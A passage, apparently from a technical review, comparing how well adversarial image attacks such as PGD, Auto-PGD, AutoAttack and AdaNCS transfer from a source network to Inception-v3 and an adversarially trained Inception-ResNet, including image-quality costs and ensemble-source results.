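|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 20.6% | 24.9% | 13.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| AutoAttack | 99.6% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100% | 36.8% | 47.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaNCS | 100% | 64.5% | 83.2% | 52.2% |

All six attacks fool the source model on nearly every image, but their success on Inception-v3 ranges from about 21% to 64.5%. Auto-PGD is designed to reach a higher loss than PGD, yet it transfers to Inception-v3 at almost the same rate. Tao and colleagues suggest that attacks on ImageNet can overfit the source model because the images have so many pixel values. Their results show that iterative attacks can transfer well when designed for it, but they did not test whether one-step FGSM still transfers better than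 plain iterative attacks.

AdaNCS transferred better than PGD, but its images were lower quality and it took about 13 times as long. On a measure of how much the attacked images differ as a set from the originals, AdaNCS scored 63.5 and PGD 13.0, where lower is better.

Attacking several source models at once is another way to avoid relying on features specific to one of them. Tao and colleagues ran iterative FGSM against three networks together and tested the examples on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. Success on the sources fell to between 80% and 92%, from 99.6% with ResNet-34 as the only source, but success on the target rose from 8.8% to 13.6%. AdaNCS's success rate on the same target rose from 36.5% to 67.5%. All three sources belonged to the Inception family, like the target, so some of the gain may come from that similarity rather than from using several models.
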